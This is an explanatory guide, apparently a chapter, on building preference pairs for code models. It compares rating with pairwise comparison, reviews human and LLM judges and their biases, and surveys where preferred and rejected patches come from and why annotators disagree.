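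Comparing two patches can be easier than scoring each one, or produce more consistent verdicts. One reason to expect this is that scores get rounded. If a reviewer would give patch A 2.35 and patch B 1.55, both become 2 on a whole-number scale, and the reviewer's preference for A is lost. Reviewers also use scales differently. If a strict reviewer rates A and a generous one rates B, B may score higher even though both reviewers prefer A. When one reviewer compares the two patches, their strictness applies to both and cancels out.

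Unlike comparison, rating gives an absolute level. It also needs fewer judgements, since ten patches need ten ratings but form 45 possible pairs. Whether comparison is worth the extra work depends on how much more consistent it is.

### How people do when they compare and when they rate

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to choose which of two items had the higher number. To make the answers comparable, they converted the numbers into comparisons. Workers who compared directly made fewer errors in all seven experiments and finished sooner.

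The advantage varied a lot in size and was smallest for the kind of judgement that matters most here. For distances between cities, 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, compared with 46% of those derived from numbers. The two tasks most similar to judging readability had no right answer, so Shah and colleagues counted disagreements between workers instead. For advertising taglines, the disagreement rate was 29% for direct comparisons and 31% for derived ones. For the relevance of search results, the rates were 22% and 27%.

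A comparison also contains less information than a number. For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave better estimates for distances and musical pitch, but numbers were slightly better for counting spelling mistakes, with an average squared error of 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons still ordered the items better in all three tasks, and preference training uses the order. Their theoretical analysis, which *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) extends, found that the better format depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on the number of items or answers. They recommend measuring the noise in a small pilot.

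Comparisons show a clearer benefit when experts judge subjective qualities. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating, on five aspects including brushwork and composition. The experts' agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective aspects. The study used 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings, but the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. They still needed the ratings to place the paintings on a meaningful scale from 1 to 5.

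The most relevant test for training is by Wang and colleagues, because they also built reward models from both kinds of data. Their annotators rated two answers to the same prompt, then said which was better and by how much. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so many real preferences did not show up in the ratings. The reward models nevertheless performed almost equally on a benchmark of known preferences, where the best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Without information on how strong each preference was, the comparison model scored 91.5. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave 93.7.

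This is good evidence that overall ratings of single outputs can carry much the same information as comparisons. But it may understate the difference between the two formats, because the annotators rated both answers just before comparing them and could make their comparison match their ratings.

When people judge in the two formats separately, the results diverge much more. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 500 human-judged pairs. Some of this disagreement is minor, because equal ratings with a stated preference counted as a disagreement, and the inconsistent pairs tended to contain answers of similar quality. But Bansal and colleagues also found cases in which annotators rated the denser answer higher, then preferred the more accurate one when comparing. The format can therefore affect the verdict by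 changing how much weight annotators give each quality.

The difference also affected evaluation. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several answers, then had people judge the picks against answers from an older model. When people compared the answers, picks from the comparison-trained reward model improved on the base model's result by 11.2 percentage points, against 5.3 for the ratings-trained one. When people rated the answers, the gains were 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the ratings-trained one. So a team that plans to judge its final model by comparisons has some reason to train on them.

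### How language models do as judges

Developers often use a language model in place of human labellers, and the evidence conflicts on whether the model judges better by comparing answers or by scoring them separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chat answers both ways. When it scored answers separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values and tied 59.8% of pairs, against 3.9% when it compared them directly. Picking the winner by comparison captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, while separate scores captured 21.1%. Both of these results include 500 easy pairs, which raise them. When the judge had to choose among four answers on a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once.

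Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that scoring answers separately was more reliable than comparing them. They took pairs in which a judge already preferred one answer and rewrote the other to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. Across four open models, judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when comparing and 9% when scoring. In another test, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

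Both studies found that a model asked to compare two answers almost always picks one. This helps when a real difference is too small to show up on a rating scale, as in many of Landesberg's pairs, but does harm when the answers differ only in tone, as in the pairs that Tripathi and colleagues constructed. Two patches that both pass the tests could be either kind of pair. A judge might pick one because it reuses an existing helper, or only because its comments sound more confident.

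Results on code give little reason to trust comparisons by default. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested language models as judges on software tasks. The best method picked correctly in about 65% of comparisons of translated code, but on newly written code even the best struggled to reach 50%. Reversing the order of the two answers often changed the verdict. The models in that study are now old, and current ones may do better.

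None of these studies had programmers both rate and compare the same patches. A developer can do this by extending the trial on passing outputs. A week or two after comparing the patches, the same reviewers rate each one separately from 1 to 5, in a new order, and the developer checks how often their ratings agree on which patch in a pair is better. If they agree as often as they did when comparing, and few pairs tie, the developer can collect ratings instead of comparisons and subtract them to form the pairs. The ratings also show which patches were good enough to merge.

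## Building the pairs: where better and worse code comes from

A trial on passing outputs needs two reviewers and about 50 tasks, but training needs far more comparisons. The Themis collection of Paul and colleagues, for example, has over 350,000 code pairs. Few teams can pay reviewers to compare that many patches, so most pairs come from existing records, such as commits and pull requests, or from language models that write or judge the code. Each source captures some axes better than others and introduces its own errors.

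### Developers comparing two outputs

The most direct method is to have a model answer the same request twice and ask developers which answer they would use. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, measured how long this takes and how often developers are right. They built CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs, and recruited 18 developers, nearly all with more than two years' programming experience.

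The labels for 1,219 of the pairs don't depend on anyone's opinion. The 660 correctness pairs each contain a human-written solution and a model's solution that failed tests. The 352 efficiency pairs each contain two working solutions, ranked by how many processor instructions they execute. The 207 security pairs each contain code in which a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it) found a vulnerability, and a repaired version that passed the same analyser.

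Three developers judged each pair. The table compares their majority verdict with language models' verdicts, in percent, with half credit for a tie. CodeFavor is Liu and colleagues' method for training small models to judge code, and the model used here has 12 billion parameters. The models' costs are converted from the relative costs that Liu and colleagues report.

| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average | Cost per pair |
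|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 84.9 | 74.9 | 59.7 | 73.2 | $6.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9 | 78.3 | 99.0 | 82.2 | about 6 cents |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.7 | 76.0 | 96.6 | 76.1 | about 0.2 cents |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, untrained | 51.4 | 69.7 | 82.9 | 68.0 | not reported |
| Mistral Nemo 12B with CodeFavor | 58.0 | 76.1 | 96.6 | 76.9 | about 0.005 cents |

Developers were much better than the models at spotting wrong code, though the models date from 2024 and current ones may have closed that gap. The developers mostly failed to see differences in security, calling 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. When they did choose, they were right about 87% of the time, judging from the scores. On efficiency, they called few ties and picked the slower program in about a fifth of all pairs. None of them reported low confidence on any of the three axes, so these mistakes could not be predicted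 from their confidence.

The benchmark's answer key came from running the code or the analyser, so the benchmark can't measure how accurate those methods are. Where they work, they are the obvious choice for these three axes. But as Liu and colleagues point out, much real code is incomplete or needs particular hardware and software versions to run.

Three developers each spent 7.8 minutes on a pair, for a total of 23.4 minutes. Liu and colleagues based the cost of $6.10 per pair on California's minimum wage, and experienced programmers cost more. For 10,000 pairs, the work would take 3,900 hours and cost $61,000 even at minimum wage.

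The other 145 pairs record which answer developers would rather use, and the only basis for each label is the developers' agreement. Liu and colleagues started from 309 programming problems, had a model write eight solutions to each, and showed developers the two that differed most. Fewer than half of the problems produced a pair without conflicting verdicts. These pairs can reflect any quality the developers considered except how well a solution fits the surrounding repository, because the problems are standalone.

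### Before and after a commit

A commit is a recorded change to a repository. It preserves the old and new versions of the code, and the developer who made it presumably thought the new one was better. Paul and colleagues turned commits into pairs in five steps:

1. They searched GitHub's public archives for commits that change a single file in an openly licensed repository.
2. They trained a separate classifier for each of five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. Language models suggested search terms for each criterion, and the commits that matched became the training examples. The classifiers then picked out further commits that very probably served each criterion.
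3. They kept commits that belonged to a merged pull request and that nobody had reverted. The repository also needed at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten issues.
4. They had several language models judge the purpose of each change, and discarded changes with several purposes or no clear one.
5. They had a language model write an instruction backwards from the change, as if the code were the answer to somebody's request.

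The fourth step reduces noise in training by removing commits that are described as speed-ups but also fix bugs. Without this step, such a commit would be labeled as an efficiency pair, although the bug fix alone would justify preferring the new version.

The fifth step is necessary because a commit message describes an edit, but a preference pair needs a request that both versions could answer. If a commit replaces a nested loop with a dictionary lookup, the instruction might be "Write a function that matches orders to customers". Both versions do that, and the new one does it faster. The method works less well for a commit that adds a feature, because the old version never attempted the feature and the pair only compares code that has it with code that doesn't.

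Commits also cover the axes unevenly. Paul and colleagues built their benchmark with the same steps, and its commits supplied 1,371 pairs for readability and maintainability and 769 for security, but only 252 for memory use and 238 for speed. The training commits all date from before March 2019, so the worse versions contain faults left by people rather than those typical of current models. Themis partly makes up for this by adding model-written answers that the team inserted bugs into, as well as programming-contest solutions.

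Reward models trained on the collection judged all five criteria well, but none of the five covers how well code fits the rest of its codebase. That criterion would be hard to add because the search is restricted to single-file changes. When a commit replaces duplicated code with a call to an existing helper, the helper is usually in another file, so the pair includes the call but not the function that justifies it.

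CodeFavor also uses commits, with a looser filter. Llama 3 70B explained the change in each of 22,469 Python commits and discarded the commits it labeled trivial or unclear, which left 20,641 pairs. It also rewrote both versions of the code to make the difference between them clearer, but the rewritten code may no longer follow the conventions of the project it came from.

### Code that a model criticises and rewrites

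CodeFavor's other source needs no human-written code. A weak model, Llama 3 8B, wrote solutions to 50,661 programming requests. The stronger Llama 3 70B reviewed each one, named its main faults and wrote an improved version. It left 17.9% of the solutions unchanged, and the rest became 41,595 pairs. Each pair comes with a written criterion taken from the critique, so in principle this method can cover any aspect of code quality that the critic can recognise.

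The critic's judgement is the weak point. Llama 3 70B picked the correct program in only 55.7% of CodePrefBench's correctness pairs, barely better than guessing, so some of its rewrites are probably no more correct than the drafts. Testing both versions would catch many of these.

The critic also has to be stronger than the model that writes the drafts. When Liu and colleagues used the 8B model both to write and to critique the drafts, it accepted 27.2% of them, and the average accuracy of the judge they trained on the pairs fell from 75.3% to 68.2%.

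They removed comments from this data because a confident comment can make faulty code look right. When they put comments back into the benchmark's code, their judges' accuracy on correctness dropped by 6% to 10%.

Training on commits produced a better judge of efficiency but a worse judge of correctness than training on critiques, which is a good reason to mix sources. The judge trained only on the commit pairs scored 54.5% on correctness and 79.3% on efficiency, while the one trained only on the critiques scored 59.8% and 70.5%. Neither source reliably improved predictions of what developers like. On the 145 developer-preference pairs, Mistral Nemo scored 66.2% before training and either 64.1% or 66.9% after it, depending on the form of its answer. With so few pairs, these differences could easily be chance.

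### Ratings against stated preferences

A third way to use language models is to collect answers from several and have another model rate each answer against a written description of good code. Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) did this for 10,000 programming requests in *CodeUltraFeedback*. They assigned each request one of five preferences: following instructions, explaining the code, efficiency, readability or coding style. Four models drawn at random from a pool of 14 answered each request, and GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5 and gave a reason for the rating. A higher-rated and a lower-rated answer to the same request form a pair.

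The method is cheap, and the developer chooses which quality to compare. But the pairs reflect the written description of that quality, which can differ from what its name suggests. The description of readability asked mainly about comments and documentation. In one published example, GPT-3.5 called an answer's code clear but gave it 2 out of 5 because its comments were too brief. A model trained on such pairs will learn to write more comments, which is the wrong habit for a repository whose maintainers prefer sparse ones.

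The prompts also add noise. Weyssow and colleagues wrote ten principles for each preference and added a random one to each model's prompt to make the answers more varied. Two answers in a pair may therefore differ because the models received different principles, which the input doesn't include.

The judge's biases also enter the data. Weyssow and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the ratings. It beat much larger models when GPT-3.5 judged the results, but the gains were less clear when GPT-4 Turbo judged them.

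### Merged and rejected pull requests

Maintainers decide on pull requests every day, and those decisions look like free preference labels. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such data "found judgements", as opposed to judgements that researchers ask people to make. Their collection of 2.8 million texts across seven fields includes merge decisions.

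Merged and rejected pull requests are hard to pair because they usually address different problems and so have no common input. When two do address the same problem, a maintainer may merge the first adequate fix and close the second as a duplicate, even if the second is better. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) lists this among the causes it found for 326 unmerged fixes.

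Many rejections have nothing to do with the code. Some of the pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues examined had titles telling maintainers not to merge them. Rejection can also depend on whether reviewers have time. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 37% of rejected performance fixes were closed within a day without any human comment. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week of inactivity, so a pull request can get a negative label just because the maintainer was busy.

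Developers can be just as hasty when they merge code. The same study found 306 fixes that developers had an agent write and then merged themselves. They merged 209 of these within an hour, nearly always without comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, took four minutes to merge a fix meant to store data for reuse. The new code never set a field that its check depended on, so the program still recomputed the data in one of the cases the fix was written for.

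A repository's past merge rate also predicts whether it will accept a fix. Repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. A model trained on pooled merge decisions could therefore predict them fairly well by recognising the repository.

The model could also learn from the pull request's description. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) used details such as description length, repository popularity and the size of the change to predict which pull requests would be merged, without analysing what the code did. Given one merged and one rejected pull request, their best model would rank the merged one higher about 68% of the time. The lengths of the title and description were among its strongest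 predictors.

Comparing fixes within the same project recovers some information about quality. *Merged, Not Measured* paired 40 merged fixes with rejected ones from the same repository and the same agent. A language model that didn't know the outcomes picked the merged fix in 33 of the 40 pairs. Its most common criticisms of the rejected fixes were that they were harder to read or added unnecessary machinery.

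Those 40 pairs still compare answers to different problems. *Learning to Commit* (Li, 2026) avoids this by having an agent attempt an old issue without seeing the solution, then compare its attempt with the change the project made. Li turns the differences into written guidance for the agent, but the two patches would also make a preference pair for the same issue. Because the preferred patch would always be the project's and the other always the model's, training might teach the model to imitate superficial signs of human authorship.

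Even a careful merge doesn't prove that the code is good. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined how often another pull request repaired a merged one within 30 days. The repair had to touch at least one of the same files, and a language model, checked against human annotators, had to confirm that it fixed the original change. Such fixes followed 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

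The rates are low, so most merged patches would keep their label. They are also minimums, because the method misses slower repairs and repairs made in other files. About half of the repairs it found came in the first week. A developer can remove some of the labelling errors, while losing few patches, by waiting 30 days before labelling a merged patch as preferred and dropping any that needed repair.

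### Accepted and dismissed review comments

A review comment points to a particular fault, so it can supply the reason that a merge decision lacks. If the author changes the code in response, the revised version becomes the preferred output and the earlier version the dispreferred one. If the author dismisses a suggested edit, the original code is preferred to the suggestion.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied how developers responded to CodeRabbit, an AI tool that comments on pull requests. Of 31,073 comments that received a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The reasons for rejection show which dismissed comments might be useful:

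| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections | What a pair would teach |
|---|---|---|
| The fault didn't exist | 43.3% | Correctness, if the suggested edit would do harm |
| The developer had chosen a known compromise | 23.7% | A decision that depends on the situation |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% | One person's taste, or the project's |
| The suggestion went beyond the pull request | 10.0% | Scope |
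| Someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% | Nothing about the code |

In one case, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling to a new function that fetched data from a server. The developer replied that the project was a prototype and did not need it yet. A pair that ranks the developer's version above the suggested one would teach a model that code without error handling is better, unless the input includes the developer's reply.

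The sample also leaves out most comments. Lin and colleagues found 332,693 CodeRabbit comments in the projects they studied, and fewer than one in ten had a reply. No reply may mean that the developer fixed the problem, ignored it or never read the comment, so it shouldn't count as a rejection. Lin and colleagues also counted a promise to deal with the problem in a separate issue as acceptance, so a developer building pairs should confirm that the relevant lines changed.

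### What the input must contain for codebase fit

A reviewer who prefers a patch because it uses an existing helper has seen the helper. The model has to see it too. This invented pair, laid out for reading, contains what it needs:

```text
INPUT
Task: add load_rates(day) to app/rates.py. It returns one day's exchange rates.
app/rates.py:       RATES_URL = "https://rates.example/v1"
app/http_utils.py:  def fetch_json(url): ...   # shared timeout and retries
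app/users.py:       profile = fetch_json(PROFILE_URL)
CONTRIBUTING.md:    Send all outgoing requests through http_utils.
```

PREFERRED OUTPUT
from app.http_utils import fetch_json

def load_rates(day):
    return fetch_json(f"{RATES_URL}/{day}")["rates"]

DISPREFERRED OUTPUT
import requests

def load_rates(day):
    response = requests.get(f"{RATES_URL}/{day}", timeout=10)
    response.raise_for_status()
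    return response.json()["rates"]
```

Both patches are readable and return the right rates, but the second does not use the project's shared retry helper or follow its written guideline. The input includes the helper's definition, an example of its use in a neighbouring file and the guideline, so the model can connect the verdict to the repository.

If we delete everything from the input except the task, the input no longer shows why one version was judged better. The model might learn that shorter functions are better, which is a generic style rule. It might also learn to call `fetch_json` in projects that have no such function.

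A second pair can make the context harder to ignore. It has the same two patches, but its guideline says that `http_utils` is being retired and new code should call `requests` directly, so the second patch is now better. Always preferring the shorter function gets one of the two pairs wrong, so a model has to use the guideline to get both right. The input should also include some irrelevant files, or the model may learn to use any helper that appears in the input.

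Finding the right context takes work because a project's norms are scattered across its files and come with conditions and exceptions, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*. Their tool, RepoNorm, collects these norms and checks them against the repository, using its history where necessary. On 121 tasks, agents' rates of producing working code were 5.8 to 9.1 percentage points higher with the tool than without it, but the differences were not statistically significant.

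Li argues that even a full copy of the current repository is not enough, because it shows the finished code but not how the project usually makes changes. One or two earlier commits of the same kind could show that. Both the repository copy and the commits must predate the change in question, or the input may contain the preferred patch.

### How much the two outputs should differ

The next pair comes from the same imaginary project. The reviewer chose the first patch because it uses the helper:

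```text
INPUT
Task: write load_rates(day). It returns one day's exchange rates.

PREFERRED OUTPUT
from app.http_utils import fetch_json

def load_rates(day):
    """Return the exchange rates for one day."""
    return fetch_json(f"{RATES_URL}/{day}")["rates"]

DISPREFERRED OUTPUT
import requests

def load_rates(day):
    response = requests.get(f"{RATES_URL}/{day}")
    return response.json()
```

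This pair is misleading even though the verdict is right. The second patch returns the server's whole reply instead of the rates, so it would fail a test. It also lacks a docstring, the short description under the function's name. A model trained on this pair could learn to prefer correct or documented code without learning anything about codebase fit.

Experiments support keeping the two outputs close. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built several sets of pairs from the same 32,000 chat prompts. In one set, Llama 3 8B wrote an answer and GPT-4 Turbo improved it while changing as little as possible. In another, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answer from scratch. A strong model worked on the preferred answers in both sets, but the revised answers overlapped much more with Llama's originals (43% of distinct tokens, against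 24% for those written from scratch).

Training Llama 3 8B on the minimal revisions gave the best results of all the sets. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found that a model can get worse when it trains on high-quality answers that differ from the rejected ones in many uncontrolled ways. The experiment used chat, but the procedure also suits code well. A reviewer or a stronger model can start with a patch that passes the tests and change only the part that doesn't fit.

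Pairs that differ on one axis show which direction is better, but not what a maintainer would choose when two good qualities conflict. A training set therefore also needs pairs with real trade-offs and a reviewer's overall verdict. One-axis pairs can be drawn from commits and rewrites with little effort, so reviewers can spend their time on the trade-offs.

The dataset needs a similar mixture of test results. In pairs meant to teach readability, scope or codebase fit, both outputs should pass the tests, because if one fails, the failure is an easier way for the model to explain the preference. But pairs in which both outputs pass can't teach how much correctness matters, so some pairs should have a clumsy patch that works as the preferred output and a tidy one that fails as the rejected output.

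Pairs in which both patches fail are best left out, because training on them would favour a broken patch. Even a preferred patch that passes the tests may be worse than what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10. If it trains on pairs in which an 8 beats a 6, it may learn to write more answers like the 8. In the widely used chat dataset from which they took their prompts, models weaker than Llama 3 8B wrote about 80% of the winning answers. A developer reusing old pairs should therefore compare a sample of the preferred patches with what the model already writes.

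## Why annotators disagree, and how to record it

Reviewers who weigh a trade-off sometimes choose different patches. Even the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. When labels conflict, a dataset developer can take the majority label, average the labels or discard them, and the best option depends on why the reviewers disagreed.

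### Disagreement over chat answers

The most detailed classification of causes comes from a study of chat answers, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They first posted it in October 2024, so its models are old. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had released only combined ones. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. In MultiPref 39% of pairs were divided, and in HelpSteer2 24% were.

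They then read samples of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
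| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Wrong or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that unclear requests and response style play a part in over 75% of disagreements. The exact shares are less certain, because the researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.59 and 0.58). Refusals matter little for code, but the other causes have counterparts there. Programmers also receive vague requests, and they argue about comments and layout much as chat users argue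 about length and format.

Reward models mostly failed to detect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie. Standard reward models trained on every individual label were no better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, and did slightly worse than chance. Given one pair of each kind, models that predicted a spread of ratings for each answer picked out the disputed pair 58% to 65% of the time.

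A language model acting as judge had the same problem, naming a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's divided pairs, about as often as when annotators agreed (73.1%). In another benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also found six ambiguous requests that one model had answered by asking what the user meant. That reply lost in five of the six. The sample is tiny, but a coding agent trained on such verdicts could learn to guess what a request means when it should ask the user.

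### Disagreement over code

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports expert ratings of 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in each pair solve the same problem but differ on one of four axes. Three experts from a pool of 73 rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option.

Their disagreement figure is the average distance between two experts' ratings of the same pair. In one pair, for example, both snippets generate Fibonacci numbers, but A has few comments and B has many. The experts rated this pair 5, 1 and 1, so the distances are 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.67.

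| Axis | How the snippets differ | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | few or many comments | 1.93 |
| Modularity | one block of code or several functions | 1.81 |
| Computational complexity | how fast time or memory use grows with the input | 1.67 |
| Readability | score on a formula based on features such as line length | 1.49 |
| All pairs | | 1.74 |

With three ratings, the gap between the highest and lowest is always 1.5 times the average difference between pairs, so it averages about 2.6 points on a five-point range. Two people choosing at random among the six possible ratings would differ by 1.94 points on average, so the experts' ratings of commenting were about as far apart as random ones. Consistent but opposite preferences could also produce this much disagreement, since an expert who always wants more comments and one who always wants fewer would be even further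 apart.

The low figure for readability may be partly due to how Mokhova and colleagues chose the pairs. They selected snippets that were either more readable and less complex or less readable and more complex, so one side often had two advantages. Rating quickly may also have added noise on every axis. In a pilot, experts rated about 90 pairs in an hour, or one every 40 seconds, far faster than the developers who judged CodePrefBench.

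Experts agree more when they judge whole programs that they can run. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers chose between answers in 470 coding conversations and agreed 83.2% of the time. The answers could differ in whether they worked, which is easier to agree on than how many comments to write. The disagreements came mainly from differences in how each expert had used the running program.

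### Four causes of a split verdict

A split between reviewers of code can have four main causes.

The simplest is a careless error. Suppose a task asks for the first `limit` items of a list:

```python
return items[:limit]        # patch A
return items[:limit - 1]    # patch B: leaves out the last item
```

A reviewer who skims may miss the difference and choose B for its better variable names elsewhere. Such errors are common even when nobody is checking correctness. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) sampled 384 pairs of ratings from each of two readability datasets, rated mostly by computer science students. The same person gave both ratings in each pair. In 32% of the pairs from one dataset and 23% from the other, they could find nothing in the code to explain the person's ratings. Clear instructions and more time can reduce careless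 errors, and running the tests first removes some opportunities for them.

Missing information is the easiest cause to cure. In one of Mokhova and colleagues' pairs, both snippets find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Their central steps work roughly like this:

```python
gcd(a - b, b)    # snippet A: repeated subtraction
gcd(b, a % b)    # snippet B: repeated division
```

Snippet A is shorter than snippet B, but it can take far more steps when the numbers are large. Two experts preferred A. The third slightly preferred B because A would be too slow on large inputs. The task didn't specify how large the numbers would be, and adding a sentence to specify this could have resolved the disagreement.

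Annotators often don't know what the person who asked for the code knew. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge pairs from which a developer had already chosen while working. The annotators' majority verdict matched the developer's choice in 83.3% of code completions, 70.0% of chat answers and 66.7% of code edits. These figures are rough because there were only 30 pairs of each kind, but they suggest that a clear majority can be wrong about what the user wanted.

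Sometimes reviewers have the same information but weigh the same axes differently. With the jsonschema patches, one reviewer might put codebase fit first and choose the chained version, while another puts readability first and chooses the split one. Explaining the task again won't help, because neither has misunderstood it. A project lead with the authority to set priorities can tell them that codebase fit comes first.

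With opposite tastes, reviewers disagree about which direction is better on a single axis. In the Fibonacci pair, the heavily commented version contains lines like these:

```python
# Base case: if n is 1, return 0
elif n == 1:
    return 0
```

One expert strongly preferred this version, and the other two preferred the one with fewer comments. The weight on commenting in the sum is positive for the first expert and negative for the other two, so no single weight can represent all three.

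An instruction can make annotators' labels agree without changing their tastes. For the 8,857 code samples in the *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told annotators to check whether the code had enough comments to be readable. A rule like this makes sense if the trained model will be used on one project with a known style, but if it will be used on many projects, the rule hides a difference in taste that will also exist among the model's users.

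A developer can separate some of these causes by showing reviewers a few pairs twice. A reviewer who changes their choice probably made an error or had no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also point out that repeats can't reveal a difference in interpretation. If one reviewer takes "readable" to mean short and another takes it to mean well explained, both can be consistent, and a developer would learn of the difference only from their reasons.

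### Order bias when models do the labelling

Language models used as judges add a source of disagreement unrelated to the code. A judge with *order bias* tends to choose the output in a particular position, either first or second.

Mokhova and colleagues tested 13 models for this and for a second kind of inconsistency. They asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then, in a new session, between snippets that matched those descriptions. GPT-5 mini picked the snippet that matched its stated preference only 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Flash 35%. Random choices would have matched about half the time.

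Qwen3-8B matched its stated preference much more often, in 90% of cases, but it did so by picking the option in the same position both times. When Mokhova and colleagues swapped the order of the options, it never kept its original choice. GPT-5 mini kept its choice in 63% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

Newer models' verdicts can still depend on the order in which the answers are shown. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chat answers, swapping the order changed an average of 21% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and 30% of Claude Opus 4.6's in one test condition. *AgentLens* (2026) compared coding agents across many tasks and found that swapping the order did not change which agent came out ahead on any of five measures. But order effects can largely cancel out in an average over many tasks, which doesn't happen within a single preference pair, where a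 wrong verdict reverses the label.

The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Mittal and colleagues discard any verdict that changes. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a changed verdict as a tie, which is harder to justify for training data, because the change shows that the judge is unreliable on that pair, not that the two outputs are equal. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, have the judge compare two programs on one criterion at a time and discard only the criteria on which its verdict changes.

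A verdict can pass the swap test and still be wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts survived the swap, they agreed with developers on 68.1% of code completions but only 54.0% of code edits. Other features of the prompt can mislead a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added distracting material to the prompt of a GPT-based judge, and the judge's accuracy at choosing between sets of tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5%.

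### What to record and what it costs

A developer who collects one label per pair can't see disagreement. Collecting three labels per pair reveals it, but 3,000 labels then cover only 1,000 pairs. A reasonable compromise is to start with three labels per pair on a sample, then continue with three only for the kinds of pair on which reviewers often disagree.

A tie option keeps reviewers from inventing a preference, but Mokhova and colleagues left it out because people tend to overuse a neutral answer. The three-field training format also can't record a tie, so the developer pays for a label that can't become a training pair. Li, Cvejić and colleagues give their judge a further option, "insufficient", for cases where the evidence doesn't allow a decision. Human reviewers could use the same option to flag missing information before it causes a split vote.

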